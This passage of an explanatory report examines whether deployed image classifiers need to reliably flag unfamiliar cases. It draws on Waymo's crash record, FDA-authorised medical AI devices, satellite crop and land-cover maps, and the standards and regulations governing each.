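Training on web-scale data could greatly reduce the problem even if models get no better at abstaining, because fewer cases would fall outside the classes they recognise. Suppose 20% of a skin clinic's patients have a condition missing from a classifier's list, and its uncertainty score flags 40% of them. The classifier then misses 120 of every 1,000 patients. If a broader model leaves only 2% of patients with a condition it can't recognise, and its score also flags 40% of them, it misses 12 of every 1,000, or 90% fewer.

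But the remaining cases become harder to manage. If both systems raise false alarms for 5% of the other patients, the share of alarms that are real falls from two-thirds to 14%, so doctors may stop checking alarms carefully. The unrecognised conditions would also be the rarest, which doctors are less likely to know.

Rarity also makes the failures harder to measure. A test set of 1,000 patients would include about 200 with unrecognised conditions in the first clinic but only 20 in the second. If many hospitals or car companies build on the same pretrained model, their systems may fail on the same cases, so a second opinion from another company's system could repeat the mistake.

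The calculation also assumes that the broader model's score is no worse than the old one. *EarthRecord* suggests that this depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 was highly accurate and abstained when it should, while Gemini 3 Flash answered most of the accessible questions correctly but almost never declined the impossible ones. A hospital or map-maker choosing between such models would therefore need to test abstention separately, using cases that the models are likely to get wrong.

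## How have these systems been deployed without reliable abstention?

Companies and governments have deployed image classifiers in all three settings without first showing that they reliably abstain on unseen classes. Driverless taxis give hundreds of thousands of rides a week, the FDA has authorised more than 1,600 medical devices that use AI, and satellite maps label nearly all the world's land. These deployments are the most direct evidence against the roadblock claim. How strong that evidence is depends on where the systems operate and what protects people when they fail.

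### Waymo's safety record

Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 and reportedly plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). It operates in 15 markets and earlier this year reported more than 500,000 paid rides a week (UA.News, *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*). Its cars gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, according to state data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

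By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares their crashes in five metropolitan areas with those of human drivers in the same places. The table shows crashes per million miles.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
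| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo doesn't report how its cars respond to unseen classes, but its breakdown of crashes by type gives a rough indication. A car that failed to react to an unfamiliar object on the road would often hit it without involving another vehicle. Waymo counts two single-vehicle crashes with injuries, compared with about 72 expected for human drivers. This comparison overstates how well the cars handle unfamiliar objects, because many human single-vehicle crashes involve alcohol, speeding or tiredness, and hitting a chain or gate at low speed rarely injures anyone.

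False alarms would make rear-end crashes more likely, since the driver behind may not stop in time when a car brakes for nothing. Rear-end crashes made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes (88 of about 180), but there were 48% fewer of them than human drivers would have had. Any false alarms were therefore not frequent or severe enough to cancel out the cars' other advantages.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, did its own comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers, using about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. The reduction was 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in San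 Francisco, but for injury crashes over a longer period. It also adjusts the human rate for unreported injuries and for the areas where its cars drive most.

IIHS concludes that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that the federal reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Companies have to report crashes but not the miles they drive. Waymo publishes its mileage anyway, but its competitors don't, so outsiders can't calculate those competitors' crash rates.

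Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that Waymo's data come only from urban roads it has mapped in advance. Waymo's human benchmark also excludes freeways, and the company says the cities in its comparison get no appreciable snow.

The mileage is also too low to rule out rare failures. A failure that has never happened in 271 million miles could still happen as often as once every 90 million miles (the upper limit at 95% confidence is 3 divided by the distance). Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June, so a fleet five times as large might drive a billion miles a year. The failure could then happen about 11 times a year.

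### Medical devices and maps

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries after its September 2026 update, about 76% of them for radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The list counts authorisations, so it doesn't show how many hospitals use each device. Many of the devices do one narrow job, such as measuring part of the heart or marking a suspicious spot on a scan, and a doctor makes the diagnosis.

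Most medical AI devices reached the market through 510(k) clearance, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* found that 96% of the 1,247 devices then on the FDA's list had taken this route. If the older device never had to abstain on diseases it wasn't trained to recognize, the comparison gives the manufacturer little reason to test whether the new one does.

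Deployment is also uneven across medical specialties. A study described in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* found few AI devices in many of the specialties that account for much of US medical care. That could be because classifiers can't handle the variety of diseases in those specialties, or equally because radiology already produces millions of digital images to train on.

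Satellite maps are also in routine use. Dynamic World produces new land-cover predictions as satellite images arrive, the European Space Agency's WorldCover divides the world's land into 11 classes, and the US Department of Agriculture publishes a national crop map every year. Since 2023, EU countries have had to monitor farmland by satellite as part of their checks on farm subsidies. But nobody counts the bad decisions based on these maps, so there is no equivalent of Waymo's crash rate.

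### Four substitutes for recognising unseen classes

Developers and operators have four main ways to limit the harm from unseen classes without a classifier that recognises them.

One way to deploy a system without reliable abstention is to set narrow operating limits, which keep it in places where unfamiliar inputs are rarer. Waymo's service areas ranged from about 130 square kilometres in Dallas and Houston to more than 900 in Phoenix, according to Bloomberg estimates relayed by Herger (2026) in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*. Such limits work for conditions a company can predict, such as road type or weather, but they wouldn't keep out unexpected objects, such as an escaped horse on a mapped street.

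Companies also tend to widen their operating limits as they grow. Waymo opened its service in Denver, where it snows every winter, on 1 September 2026. The published crash comparison is therefore weak evidence of how its cars will perform there.

Medicine relies mostly on human review. In 2018 the FDA authorised software from Viz.ai that checks brain scans for signs of a blocked artery and alerts a stroke specialist if it finds them. Doctors still read the scans in the usual way, so they should still diagnose a stroke that the software misses, but later. A scan that shows a brain abscess, which the software doesn't look for, would trigger no alert and keep its place in the queue. The radiologist should still find the abscess, but later than if the software had flagged the scan as unfamiliar.

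An independent check compares the classifier's output with information from another source. In the EU, farmers who claim subsidies declare what they grow in each field, and the authorities can compare this with satellite images. If a classifier with no sunflower class labels a sunflower field as maize, a correct declaration will conflict with the label, and the authorities can ask for a photograph of the field. If the farmer wrongly declared maize, the declaration matches the label and the error goes unnoticed. A second sensor on a car has the same weakness with objects that both sensors detect poorly, such as a thin chain.

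The remaining substitute for reliable abstention is to monitor systems in use and update them after a failure. After one of its cars drove into floodwater in San Antonio, Waymo sent an interim update to all the affected vehicles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*. Unlike a human driver's mistake, one car's mistake can therefore change the behaviour of the whole fleet, but the update comes too late to help the first car that meets a new hazard.

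Monitoring also misses failures that nobody records. In March 2026 a Waymo car reportedly blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. The Verge Today (2026) notes that such incidents rarely appear in the data companies must give the federal government, because those data cover crashes. A skin classifier that labels a rare cancer as harmless may leave even less of a record.

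These substitutes work better in combination. If operating limits keep out 90% of objects from unseen classes and obstacle detection lets the car avoid 95% of the rest, 0.5% remain. That calculation assumes the objects inside the limits are no harder to detect than those outside.

### Rules for driverless cars

None of the main standards and regulations for driverless cars sets a minimum detection rate for unseen classes or requires developers to measure their system's rate. The table shows what they require instead.

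| Rule | Main requirement | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Find hazards that the design can't handle and reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level | Voluntary international standard, published in 2022 |
| UL 4600 | Make a documented case that the vehicle is acceptably safe | Voluntary standard, first published in 2020 |
| UN Global Technical Regulation 26 | Safety case, audits and monitoring in use | Adopted in June 2026, but has no effect until countries put it into national law |
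| UN Regulation 185 | The same technical requirements, for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals | Awaiting adoption |
| EU rules for driverless vehicles | Official approval, including tests | In force since 2022, amended in March 2026 |

ISO 21448 deals most directly with unfamiliar situations. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether developers know about them. An unseen object that the car handles badly would be an unknown hazardous scenario. Developers use road tests and simulation to find such scenarios so that they can fix them. They can also estimate how often hazardous events of any kind still happen, which lets them bound the total risk without listing every possible object. This estimate measures harm rather than how well the car detects unseen objects, and harm is arguably the better target for a car that can avoid an obstacle without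 naming it.

Philip Koopman, who criticised Waymo's handling of the San Francisco outage, was the main author of the safety standard UL 4600. The standard requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. Developers have to consider gaps in what the car can recognise, but the standard sets no pass mark.

The UN rules also rely on a safety case. The draft required a driving system to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). It also had to detect and respond to objects that matter for driving, which would include a horse. But the law firm Sidley Austin notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft contained no objective, quantitative performance requirements.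 GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records a co-chair of the group that wrote the rules explaining that they depend less on strict tests than on safety management, the safety case and monitoring.

Regulation 185 will count as adopted on 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object, under the United Nations' procedure (2026). Each country that signed the agreement underlying the parallel global regulation, including the United States, should start adopting that regulation or explain in writing why it can't, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't copy the text into its own regulations.

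Manufacturers must describe a system's operating limits, including its locations, road types, weather, lighting and traffic. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that if the system needs a human to take over and nobody responds, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe, controlled state. This works well for limits the car can check, such as by comparing its position with a map or measuring the rain. The car can't check for unseen classes in the same way. If it confidently labels a horse as a pedestrian, that label gives no sign that the car has left its operating limits, and the car may well still be inside them.

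The EU's rules include something closer to a test for unknown objects. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), manufacturers can get driverless vehicles approved only in small series of up to 1,500 registrations a year for each type. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) opens the way to unlimited numbers of self-parking cars, at no more than 30 km/h. These cars must avoid every collision with a road user or obstacle in their path, whatever class the object belongs to.

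To check this, testers put an object on ramps, behind curves and in parking spaces, and the car has to stop for it. The object is the "smallest relevant object", which the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect. The manufacturer specifies what that is. The basic test therefore uses an object the manufacturer has already declared detectable, although authorities can demand additional scenarios.

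After the fatal Tempe crash, NTSB (2019) asked the US federal regulator, NHTSA, to make companies submit a safety self-assessment before testing on public roads, and to evaluate whether their safeguards were adequate. It also asked Arizona to require a plan for dealing with inattentive operators. NHTSA (2020) replied that it would keep the self-assessments voluntary, because developers didn't agree on how to evaluate them. The recommendations focused on managing the risks of testing and didn't call for a test of whether a car could recognise that an object was unfamiliar.

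NHTSA has required crash reports since 2021, but the US still had no federal regulation specifically for automated driving systems in March 2026, according to Sidley. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a safety defect.

### Rules for medical devices and maps

The FDA judges a device by its intended use, so if a manufacturer says its software detects one disease, the main evidence is how well it detects that disease in the intended patients. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommends that manufacturers of AI-enabled devices describe their training and test data, report performance for different groups of patients, disclose known limitations and plan for monitoring. Separate guidance lets them get advance authorisation for specified software updates. FDA guidance isn't legally binding, and neither document sets a detection rate for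 diseases that a device isn't intended to detect.

The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to allow effective human oversight, but it doesn't specify a detection rate for unseen classes. As passed in 2024, the Act set August 2027 as the start date for these duties for medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date to as late as August 2028. For cars, the Act leaves such requirements to vehicle-approval law.

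Makers of general land-cover maps can publish them without approval. They usually report accuracy on a sample of reference sites, but this is voluntary, and the reported accuracy may not reveal classes missing from the map. The EU's farm-monitoring system is an exception. The law requires member states to assess its quality every year because governments use the system's results to decide payments. A commercial map-maker selling a similar map to an insurer would have no equivalent duty.

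Regulators would find it hard to set a required detection rate in any of the three fields, because the result depends on which unseen classes the testers choose. In Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz's tests, the same score detected most of the images in one collection but few in another. If regulators published their test objects, developers could train on them, so the objects would no longer be unseen. Regulators could instead keep a secret collection and replace it regularly. The organisers of the 2019 skin cancer challenge similarly withheld training images of their "unknown" category. A secret test could still identify poor classifiers, but a good result would guarantee little.

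### Was abstention unnecessary, or its absence tolerable?

On one reading, deployment shows that reliable abstention was never essential. Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, which benefits passengers whether or not the cars can tell that an object is unfamiliar. The company also grew from a few markets to 15 in about two years. If unseen classes were a serious obstacle, each new city should have brought new failures involving unfamiliar objects, yet none of Waymo's 2026 recalls clearly involved one.

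Another interpretation is that companies deployed these systems only where they could tolerate the lack of abstention. Waymo limits its cars to selected areas and has remote staff to help them, while most medical devices leave the final decision to a doctor. The EU still caps the number of most kinds of driverless vehicle. Without these protections, unseen classes could cause much more harm, and developers couldn't predict how much from the current safety record.

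Waymo's road record fits both readings, because the company succeeded with its protections in place. Waymo's cars may also be good at abstaining, since they ask for help when uncertain and the company may have private methods that work better than the published ones. Researchers can't tell without data on how often the cars meet unfamiliar objects and what they do next, which Waymo doesn't publish.

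In medicine, the second interpretation is stronger. A radiologist who reads every scan can correct errors that would otherwise affect the patient, so the number of authorised devices is weak evidence that classifiers could work safely alone. Global maps are less confined, and some cover regions where their makers had no ground samples. Their continued use shows that customers will accept maps without reliable abstention, but those who never check them against the land may not know what errors they contain.
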